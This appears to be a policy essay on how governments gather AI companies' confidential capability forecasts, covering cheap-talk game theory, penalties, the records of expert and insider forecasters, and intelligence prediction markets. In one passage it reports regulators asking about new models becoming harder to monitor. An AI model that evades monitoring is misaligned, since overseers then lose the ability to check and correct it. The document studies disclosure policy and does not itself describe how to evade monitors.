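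Under these agreements, a company provides a model and the government tests it. Officials don't have to take the company's word for what the model can do, but they learn about one model at a time, usually shortly before its public release. They can make their own forecast by extrapolating from the scores of successive models, but it would lack the most useful thing insiders know, which is whether the current training run is going better than expected.

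Companies can pass that on in private briefings. A conversation lets officials ask follow-up questions, and executives may say more when nothing is in writing. But officials can't score a forecast that exists only in someone's memory of a meeting, and a remark such as "we think things will move very fast next year" fits almost any outcome. The EU's form is clumsier, but it leaves a dated estimate and an explanation that other officials can look up later.

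Confidential disclosures to governments have included findings as well as forecasts. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

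The Record (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. A year earlier, the same companies might have told officials that their models had, say, a 30% chance of finding such weaknesses by the end of 2026. That warning would have given network operators an extra year to change their encryption, but no agency could have confirmed the forecast, and many officials would have ignored it.

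The channels differ mainly in how far ahead they look and how much officials can verify.

| Channel | What officials receive | Forecast or test result? |
|---|---|---|
| EU framework | When the company expects to exceed its highest tier so far | Forecast |
| EU Model Report | Scores, sample outputs and a six-month outlook | Mostly test results |
| SB 53 summary | The company's assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Judgement about models it already has |
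| 2024 Commerce proposal | Training planned within six months, and safety tests | Plans and test results |
| CAISI agreements | Access to models | Test results that officials produce themselves |
| December 2026 disclosure | Weaknesses that models found in cryptography | Finding that experts can check |

### Why a private date may say little

A company that gives officials a forecast date usually cares how they use it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a well-informed adviser can tell a decision-maker who wants something slightly different. Their model concerns cheap talk, messages that are free to send and that the listener cannot check.

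Suppose the true date is a point on a scale from 0 (soon) to 1 (far off). The company knows the point, while officials think every point is equally likely. Officials want their estimate to match the truth. The company wants their estimate to be 0.1 too high, or one year too late if the scale covers ten years, perhaps because they will then regulate later. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the officials' estimate and the one it wants.

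Officials can't take a company's exact dates at face value. If they did, a company that expected to cross a threshold in two years would say three. Officials would anticipate this and subtract a year, and the company would then say four.

A vague answer can still be honest. Suppose the company can say only "within three years" or "later than three years". Officials who hear the first will guess the middle of that range, 1.5 years, and those who hear the second will guess 6.5 years. A company whose true date is exactly three years wants officials to believe four, which is 2.5 years from either guess, so it has no reason to prefer one message. If the true date is earlier, the first guess is closer to what the company wants, and if it is later, the second is, so the company does best by telling the truth.

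No other dividing line works. If *x* is the line on the scale from 0 to 1, and *b* is the company's bias, officials will guess *x*/2 or (1 + *x*)/2. The company must be indifferent when the truth lies on the line, so its preferred value, *x* + *b*, has to be halfway between the two guesses:

x + b = (1 + 2x)/4, which gives x = 1/2 − 2b

A bias of 0.1 puts the line at 0.3. As the bias grows, the line moves towards 0, reaching it at a bias of 0.25. A company that wants officials to be 2.5 years or more too relaxed can therefore convey nothing, even if it has perfect knowledge. Smaller biases allow more detail. The maximum number of distinct messages is the largest *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1, so a bias of 0.05 permits three and a bias of 0.01 permits seven.

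With no information, officials' typical error on the ten-year scale is about 2.9 years. Even a forecast limited to two messages, "within three years" or "later than three years", reduces it to about 1.8 years.

Officials also learn more from "within three years" than from "later than three years," because the first message covers a short period instead of seven years and runs against the company's interest. By this logic, a regulator reading the EU's timeline estimates should pay more attention to companies that say a dangerous tier is close than to those that say it is far away.

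That advice depends on the direction of the bias, which officials may not know. A company that hopes for government contracts, or for rules that would burden its smaller rivals, may want officials to think the date is sooner than it is. Then the line moves to 0.7, and "more than seven years away" becomes the informative message. Senator Moreno's complaint about Anthropic's "alarmist approach" amounts to an accusation of this second bias. If officials suspect both biases, they can't fully trust either message.

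Asking several companies doesn't necessarily help. *A Model of Expertise* (Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, 2001) extended the analysis to two equally well-informed experts who speak in turn. Consulting both is worthwhile if their biases point in opposite directions. If both lean the same way, officials do no better than by listening to the less biased one. Pooling real forecasts has a benefit that this model leaves out, because companies know different things and their honest errors partly cancel. But if every company wants officials to believe a date one year too late, the average will be a year late too.

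Confidentiality can make a forecast less credible. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed that an adviser can be more credible when addressing two audiences together than when addressing either alone. An AI company may want investors to expect fast progress and regulators to expect slow progress. If it makes one public forecast, exaggerating in either direction would hurt it with one of the audiences, so the two incentives may roughly cancel out. In a confidential filing, it can forecast slow progress to the regulator without disappointing investors. Confidentiality can also make a forecast more credible, since a company might tell a regulator privately what it would never say in front of its rivals.

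The model assumes that the company knows the date exactly and that the two sides meet only once. Real companies are unsure of their own progress, and their staff would have to go along with a slanted forecast. They also deal with the same regulators for years, so they benefit from a reputation for accuracy. These differences probably make real forecasts more informative than those in the model, but companies would still be tempted to slant them.

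### What tests and penalties change

A test lets a company show officials something they can check, so they don't have to take its word. Suppose officials know that every company has run a certain hacking test, on which high scores are alarming, and each company may choose whether to reveal its score. Officials will at first assume that a silent company has about an average score, so companies with below-average scores will publish theirs. This raises the average among the silent companies, so the safest of them now have a reason to publish too. The process continues until every company except the one with the highest score has had a reason to publish. The economist Paul Milgrom set out this argument in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

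The argument fails if officials can't tell whether a company has run the test, since a company that says nothing might have no result to report. It also fails if the company can get a low score by making little effort to draw out the model's abilities. OpenAI acknowledges the second problem by treating the result of one round of such efforts as a minimum, because better tools may reveal more later. The EU's rules address both problems by requiring companies to run state-of-the-art evaluations and report all the relevant results.

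Test results can make a company's private forecast less informative. If a test shows, on the same ten-year scale, that the threshold is at most five years away, officials' typical error falls to about 1.4 years before the company says anything. The company still wants them to be a year late, and that bias is now large compared with the remaining uncertainty. The same calculation puts the new dividing line at half a year, so the company can credibly say only "within six months" or "later than that", which reduces the error to about 1.2 years. If the test had narrowed the range to four years or less, the company's forecast would have added nothing.

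Better testing therefore reduces the need for confidential forecasts. Tests of current models still can't supply some valuable information, such as the planned size of the next training run or a new method that works in small experiments. Companies can document this information, and the Code covers some of it. Model Reports have to include material changes such as newly discovered scaling laws, which relate a model's abilities to the resources spent on training it, and designs that make training much more efficient.

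Penalties directly reduce the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose a company would save €40 million by persuading officials to expect the threshold a year late, because it could delay expensive safeguards, and that the benefit follows the same squared rule as before. The first few months of exaggeration would then save the company money at a rate of €80 million a year, so a fine of at least €80 million for each year of exaggeration would make an honest date its best choice. If officials catch only one lie in four, the fine has to be at least €320 million for each year.

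The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to the Commission's formal requests for information. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, close to what the example requires. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. A date that a company supplies under the voluntary Code is not an answer to a formal request, but the Commission could formally ask how the company arrived at the date.

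Detecting a dishonest forecast is much harder than fining a company for one. A wrong date doesn't prove dishonesty, and a rule that punished every miss would lead companies to give very wide ranges. Investigators would need evidence of what the company believed at the time, such as a staff survey, a planning document or a budget that assumed an earlier date. SB 53 has the same difficulty, because its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

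Using internal forecasts as evidence could also discourage companies from making them. Lawyers may advise against even a Slack poll of engineers if the results could later contradict the official estimate. Regulators could reduce this risk by asking companies to submit staff survey results along with the official estimate and to explain any gap between the two.

Scoring is a milder penalty. A company that believes it has a 60% chance of exceeding its highest cyber tier within a year, but tells the AI Office 20%, worsens its expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.40. After several years of half-yearly forecasts, that pattern would stand out. But the company normally decides when a model has crossed a tier, so it could improve its score by delaying the announcement. An outside body would have to judge the outcome, using the same tests for every company.

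Under the Code, a company that forecasts too late a date can face delays even if no one investigates it. Each tier requires safeguards, and a company may not go ahead with a model unless it can show that the risks are acceptable. If it tells the AI Office that a tier is three years away and reaches it in one, it may have to hold back a finished model while it builds the safeguards. Forecasting an early date also has a drawback, because officials will expect the company to prepare. If a company forecasts a near date and starts spending on security, its forecast is more believable than if it had only given a percentage.

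Officials still have little ability to verify what companies tell them. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders that month from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They objected that the most demanding rules rely on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. If officials can't yet check those claims, they are far from being able to check a forecast.

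Employees could help keep these forecasts accurate. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy company is that nobody suffers for giving the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks. The chairs also wanted the AI Office to have a dedicated channel for anonymous whistleblowers. The Commission opened a reporting tool for breaches of the AI Act in November 2025. If a company's official date were two years later than anyone on its training team believed, an engineer who knew this would have a reason to use the tool. A company that feared such a report would be more careful about the date.

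### What secrecy protects, and whom it leaves out

The discovery about cryptography shows why some information should reach governments first. If Anthropic and OpenAI had published their methods, criminals could have started using them the same day, while banks and ministries take years to replace their encryption. Forecasts are rarely as dangerous, but they can be if they include specific reasons. The statement "We expect to automate vaccine design by 2028" is harmless, but naming the training method behind that belief would help rivals and hostile states.

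Secrecy can also make people more candid, as the Federal Reserve's experience with transcripts suggests. Executives would have good reason to say little if every forecast they made reached the newspapers. Confidential filing lets a company admit to wide uncertainty without frightening investors.

Government actions tend to reveal something of even well-kept secrets. On 2 December, three days before the companies' announcement, the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards, as The Record reported. An attentive reader could have guessed that something had happened. Governments have little reason to collect confidential forecasts they never act on, but acting on a forecast reveals part of it.

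Companies excluded from these private discussions have complained, and they have reason to. If officials work out tests with a few leading developers and don't publish them, those developers can prepare before other companies know what the tests are. They may also propose tests that suit their own models and safeguards. A smaller company can't object to a threshold it hasn't seen, or tell whether a rival's private forecast persuaded officials to set it.

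There is a reasonable case for talking to the largest developers first, since they have the most advanced models and the most to report. The chairs of the EU's safety chapter also wanted its duties to apply to only a handful of companies, and worried that the threshold of 10^25 operations would soon cover hundreds of models. Governments can limit who must report and still publish the rules. The EU publishes its questions and keeps the answers confidential, so a company that has never dealt with the AI Office can read exactly what it would have to disclose. A US framework could do the same, with a classified annex for the few tests that would help an attacker.

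Publishing the questions would also help outsiders judge the forecasts without seeing them. If the AI Office released its common questions in advance, independent forecasters could answer them publicly. Officials could then compare the companies' confidential dates with the public ones and find out after a year or two whether privileged access had made the companies more accurate.

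## How accurate AI insiders' forecasts have been

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of insiders' and outsiders' forecasting accuracy. It would require people inside and outside the AI companies to answer the same questions at the same time, and somebody to score both sets of answers later. The nearest substitutes are LEAP, whose industry group mostly works outside the leading companies; a survey of forecasts for 2025 that didn't sort its answers by employer; and company leaders' public remarks, which usually didn't include a probability. Google's staff forecasting contest on language models produced no forecast of ChatGPT to score, because nobody had asked for one.

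This evidence shows that outsiders have mostly underestimated AI progress. The evidence that insiders forecast it better is much weaker, and the evidence that they did so because of secret knowledge is weaker still.

### What the expert panel expected

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven of the hardest problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

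On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down (Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, followed in November, also with AI. The experts had thought such a result more likely than not by 2040, but it came about a year after their forecast.

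If LEAP counts the proofs, the Brier score will be 0.81 for the 2027 forecast and 0.64 for the 2030 forecast. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% would have scored 0.25. One surprise isn't enough to show that the experts are badly calibrated, and some of them may have been forecasting something other than AI's ability. The prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, and many of the more sceptical panellists argued that this made the early dates almost impossible whatever AI could do.

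Industry staff had no visible advantage. Computer scientists, economists, policy specialists, industry professionals, superforecasters and the public all gave similar answers. LEAP's expert groups rarely differed on other questions either. Murphy and colleagues found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%.

The disagreement was within the groups. A quarter of the experts put the chance of a solution by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less. They differed partly over whether to believe an insider. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, had said that the company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems and would need a year or a year and a half. Panellists with high forecasts often cited this, while those with low forecasts ignored it or dismissed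 it as corporate talk. One sceptic instead cited the president of the institute that awards the prizes, a mathematician who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. A rival company produced the solution about twenty months after Hassabis spoke, two months later than the longer of his two estimates. A forecaster would have done better to trust Hassabis, despite his commercial interest, than the institute's president.

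The panel also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, several hundred very difficult math problems whose answers a computer can check. The median expert expected AI to solve 75% of them by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected a score of 90% or more by then. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) puts the best score at 94% in September 2026. Todd, who is on the panel, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026.

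AI also beat experts' forecasts on hard coding problems, and did so sooner. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert thought the best model would solve 14% of the hard problems in a test called LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on that post that the hard subset had only 15 problems, so 14% meant about two and 33% meant five. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025, possibly because the set of problems keeps changing.

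OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, while the survey was still open, and its staff had presumably been using it for some time before then. An insider could have beaten the panel on this question just by knowing what the company was about to release.

The same thing happened with METR's task-length measure. METR measures how long software tasks take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. That length stood at 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute began asking panellists what it would be at the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had by then been using that model for more than ten weeks.

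In October, Todd thought a forecast of 6 hours by the end of 2026 was on track. The final figure will depend partly on which models METR tests. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may lead it to publish late or skip some releases.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. A month later, her software engineering forecasts already seemed to her "much too conservative" (Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026)).

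### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022, before ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had been resolved. Four of these were about AI: its scores on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the date when it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, specialists had given the four actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad gold, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, specialists had given 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

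Expertise clearly helped on those four questions. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also reports that specialists did worse than superforecasters on climate technology questions. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Specialists expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

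Specialists in both AI and hydrogen expected more from their technology than the superforecasters did. That made them more accurate about AI, where progress sped up, and less accurate about hydrogen, where it didn't. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. So the AI specialists may have been better informed, or they may have had the usual optimism of people about their own field, which happened to be right about AI.

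In the tournament, individual forecasters, including specialists, did no better than the mechanical rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median did not beat extending the trend. Insiders therefore add most when they know the trend is about to break, as Anthropic's staff did in early 2026 when they saw Mythos Preview's scores.

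Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters added 0.39 points on a ten-point scale to their estimate of AI's impact by 2040, about twice as much as the experts added. They now expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert expects this by 2030.

### One number from inside OpenAI

The best evidence of how useful inside information is comes from a survey that wasn't designed to measure it. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents, 413 of whom appear in the final ranking. Respondents came mostly through the site's newsletter and posts on X. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines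 to outperform people at every task by 2030.

Epoch AI, a research group that worked on the results with the organisers, published the outcomes below. About a third of respondents also chose to give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

| Measure | Level shown to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
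| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

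On the five tests, the ranges contained the answer 81% of the time on average, which is almost perfect calibration. The respondents were much too cautious about revenue and overestimated public concern. By contrast, participants in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy analysed, underestimated progress on tests but overestimated other measures, including economic ones.

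The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but forecasts were much higher after OpenAI announced, halfway through the survey, that a model called o3 had scored about 25%, against a previous best of 2%. The median was roughly 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. People at OpenAI must have known the score before the public did, and anyone there who answered in early December could have used it.

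Learning OpenAI's score for o3 cut the typical error by about two-thirds, but it also led people to overshoot. OpenAI had measured that score internally, and it was higher than the 18.7% that Epoch AI got as its best result when it tested o3. The Epoch AI researcher who wrote up the survey had also expected a final score clearly above 50%, despite working for the organisation that built the test.

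Some respondents forecast a low figure for Cybench because they expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which would attract scrutiny. An employee would have had a better idea of what the company meant to publish.

The ranking includes at least one former insider, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. He came 41st of 413 overall and eighth of the 138 who answered before o3. Two of his colleagues, who answered after o3 and so had more information, came 10th and 16th. These are good results, but Cotra came third without having worked at an AI company. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* discloses that Eli Lifland, who also works there, chose the scoring method and ruled on the outcomes, and stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason.

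### What company leaders predicted

Leaders of AI companies have access to what their staff know and often talk about the future, but few of their predictions include a date and a testable outcome. These are some that do.

| Who and when | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | AI likely to exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
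| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Wrong, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Demis Hassabis, January 2025 | A Millennium problem within 12 to 18 months | About 20 months, and OpenAI got there |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within six months | Wrong |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | Open for another year |
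| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years | Open, with no large effect so far |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | Artificial general intelligence probably before January 2029 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis, August 2025 | Something like artificial general intelligence in five to ten years | Open |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks well-known predictions, had settled five by September. It marked four as misses. Three were the forecasts by Musk, Altman and Amodei, and the fourth was by Geoffrey Hinton, who was working part-time for Google when he said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the US rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. The only hit came from an outsider, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky,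 who had bet against Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025.

Todd examines a similar record and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that company leaders' forecasts were the most accurate, followed by those of experts, with superforecasters and the public furthest off. Leaders expected only slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders promise in six months arrives in six to eighteen months.

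The two verdicts differ because the website scores whether the event happened by the stated date, while Todd measures how far off the date was. Suppose that in January 2025 a company leader gave a 90% chance to a Millennium solution by July 2026 and 95% by December 2026, a mathematician gave 2% and 5%, and the solution came between the two deadlines. On the July question the leader scores 0.81 (lower is better) and the mathematician almost 0. On the December question, five months later, the leader scores almost 0 and the mathematician 0.90. Averaged over both questions they nearly tie, and every later deadline would favour the leader.

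Todd's method is usually the more useful for planning. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem of this kind was about 2054. Hassabis's forecast was off by two months, and the survey's median was off by 28 years. But a government that spent money in 2025 on the assumption that AI would soon write 90% of all code would have been misled.

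People outside the companies can also publish aggressive forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, seemed extreme at the time. Todd reports that events have since moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. It underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

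### Why a good record need not mean inside knowledge

Since 2022, people who tended to predict fast AI progress have generally been more accurate than people who didn't, regardless of what either group knew. Company leaders need to attract investors and recruit staff, so they would tend to predict fast progress even without confidential information, and their record would look much as it does now.

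Questions on which optimistic forecasts turn out wrong can separate forecasters with knowledge from those who are only enthusiastic. The AI Digest's respondents expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified, which was also the worst question for at least one of the high-ranking AI Futures Project forecasters. Kokotajlo was too bullish on RE-Bench as well. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' annualized revenue at the end of 2026 looks too high. An insider with real information should do well on such questions too, because they would know which projects are stuck. Nobody has collected enough of company leaders' forecasts to check this, and leaders rarely announce that something will take longer than people think.

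Selection effects also make insiders' accuracy harder to judge. By its own account, AI Forecast Ledger collects the loudest predictions, which are more likely to be wrong than the quiet ones. Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed pointed out that AI companies attract people who already believe in rapid AI progress, so when company leaders turn out to be right, it may be more because of that belief than because of their access to inside information.

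Insiders can also make their predictions come true. In late summer 2026, OpenAI heard rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a Millennium problem. They had not quite solved one, but OpenAI set its agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, and the agents found a proof in 88 hours. One of the company's researchers put the cost at several million dollars. Before OpenAI decided to make the attempt, an employee could have known that the new model was very good at mathematics, but not that a proof would arrive in September. Afterwards, a few people could have forecast it with near certainty because they had ordered the attempt.

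Governments should want to hear insiders' forecasts of their own companies' progress, but accuracy on those forecasts would be weak evidence that insiders can predict AI's wider economic effects. Amodei, for example, has some control over how good Anthropic's models become and very little over the unemployment rate. Insiders can also misjudge their own work, as METR's trial of developers who overestimated their own speed suggests.

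Companies also influence the tests. Epoch AI notes that many of them tune their models to do well on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and can see the problems and solutions, except for 50 questions that Epoch AI held back.

AI companies can change the definitions a forecast depends on. The AI Digest had asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. In April 2025 the company rewrote its risk framework and dropped the category for persuasion, so nobody could score that forecast. Binksmith and colleagues expected the question on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to become unscorable too, but the organisers eventually ruled that GPT-5.2 had met the old definition. The three questions that could be settled all resolved yes, and the median forecasts for them were 60%, 65% and 30%. Their average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse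 than answering 50% each time.

Wording affects the leaders' record too. Altman wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce, which is hard to get wrong. Whether Amodei's 90% forecast was accurate depends on whose code counts, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies but wrote a far smaller share elsewhere in 2025.

### Short-range accuracy and long-range beliefs

The evidence so far gives little support for trusting insiders more about 2035, even if the missing test were run and showed that they predict next year's scores better than anyone else.

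In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher test scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Across the five tests, the early group's accuracy score averaged −0.014 and the late group's +0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. A gap that small could easily be chance. People who forecast the same scores can still disagree about what the tests mean, and this is largely how Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, differs from Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades.

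In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought it was that AI or anything else would cause a catastrophe by 2100. LEAP aims to learn more by asking the same people short-range and long-range questions for years. The tournament's next large batch of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the specialists at 9%.

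## Secret forecasting platforms inside governments

Researchers have compared how well people with and without access to secret information forecast wars, elections and weapons tests, but no such comparison exists for AI. In 2013 and 2014, US intelligence staff with access to secret reports forecast the same 139 events as volunteers without that access, and researchers scored both groups. Intelligence services also have the longest record of collecting forecasts in confidence, so their experience is the best guide to what officials do with them.

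### A market on the classified network

The US government's first attempt at a forecasting platform was a public market on political events in the Middle East. The Pentagon's research agency announced it in 2003 and cancelled it the next day after an outcry. In 2010 the intelligence services' research agency, IARPA, and the office that sets standards for analysts opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on a classified network that only US intelligence staff could use.

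Traders bet points instead of money, to avoid conflicts of interest, and the market set prices using Hanson's rule. The questions were narrow and had deadlines. A typical one might ask whether fighting between two armed groups would kill at least 100 people in a single week before the new year. Administrators usually settled them using reports from BBC News, Reuters or The Economist. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, an average of 44 each, though only several hundred people traded regularly.

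The market had plenty of users, but no office took it on permanently. IARPA develops methods and expects other offices to run them. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint assessments, took over the market and then handed it back. IARPA decided that running a finished system was outside its remit, and the funding ran out in 2020. Perry World House (2022), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reported that the Council would pilot a forecasting platform again. The Council does not seem to have said publicly what happened to the pilot.

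### The market and the written reports

Samotin and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner, which found that the market had forecast better than the agencies' written reports, so poor accuracy does not explain the closure.

Such a comparison is difficult because the reports rarely contain numbers. Stastny and Lehner chose 41 reports that analysts from several agencies had written together between October 2012 and May 2014. They turned statements from the reports into 99 questions, 71 precisely worded and 28 vague, and posted these on the market. They also asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and state the probability they implied for each question.

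The market's forecasts missed the outcome by an average of 30 percentage points, compared with 42 for the probabilities that readers inferred from the reports. Market participants also had newer information, because each question appeared at least 13 days after the report was published. But when the readers adjusted for recent events, their average miss fell only to 39 points.

Neither the market nor the intelligence reports were well calibrated. Of 15 events that the market rated between 60% and 80% likely, four happened. The typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency was about 22 percentage points for the market and 31 for the reports. Both overestimated how often events would happen, probably because intelligence reports tend to cover possibilities that would be serious if they came true, and most don't.

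The study's weak point is its five readers, whose estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered. Ministers reading the same page could therefore have come away with very different probabilities. The disagreement also weakens the comparison, because the reports' score depended heavily on who read them.

The psychologist David Mandel reanalysed the data and found that the readers' own opinions had probably influenced their answers. The readers had written down a personal forecast for each question before opening the report. Across the five readers, the accuracy of these personal forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of the forecasts they then inferred from the reports. Stastny and Lehner had noticed some influence but judged it small.

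Mandel also found that the personal forecasts were more accurate than the ones the readers attributed to the reports, with average Brier scores of 0.19 and 0.25. The personal forecasts, made by five analysts working alone, were about as accurate as those of a market with thousands of members, so the study can't show that the market improved on its members' own judgement.

The reports had value beyond their implied forecasts. In 37 cases, a reader moved their own forecast away from a report's conclusion after reading it, and in 32 of these the new forecast was closer to the truth. The readers had apparently used the report's evidence but rejected its inference. This gives officials who collect confidential forecasts a reason to ask for explanations as well as numbers.

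### Volunteers without clearance

The market's traders and the people who wrote the reports all had access to secrets, so that study can't show whether secrets help. Another comparison comes from a tournament that IARPA also funded, from 2010 to 2015, in which research teams competed to produce the best forecasts using people outside the agencies. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. It trained its volunteers to avoid common biases, put some of them in teams, and identified the most accurate, whom it called superforecasters.

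Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and colleagues compared the project with the classified market in the programme's third year. According to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate on the 139 shared questions. If that figure is a difference in Brier scores, the typical error was about 19% smaller.

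A stronger version of the result became famous. In November 2013 David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepted messages. But fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed by then, and Goldstein's comparison included no group made up only of superforecasters, since its winning method also drew on ordinary volunteers.

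That method was a formula that took recent forecasts, gave more weight to those from people with good records and relevant knowledge, and then pushed the average away from 50%. Suppose five people each put the chance of a coup at 70%, but for different reasons, such as troop movements or unpaid army wages. Somebody who knew all five reasons would be more confident than any one of the five people. One way to correct for this is to square the odds, which turns 70% into 84%.

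technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review whose writers used forum usernames, list several problems with the comparison. Goldstein and colleagues tried twenty methods and singled out the winner after seeing the results. They replied that several others came within 2% of it. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the classified market. And the volunteers' scoring rule gave them a reason to exaggerate.

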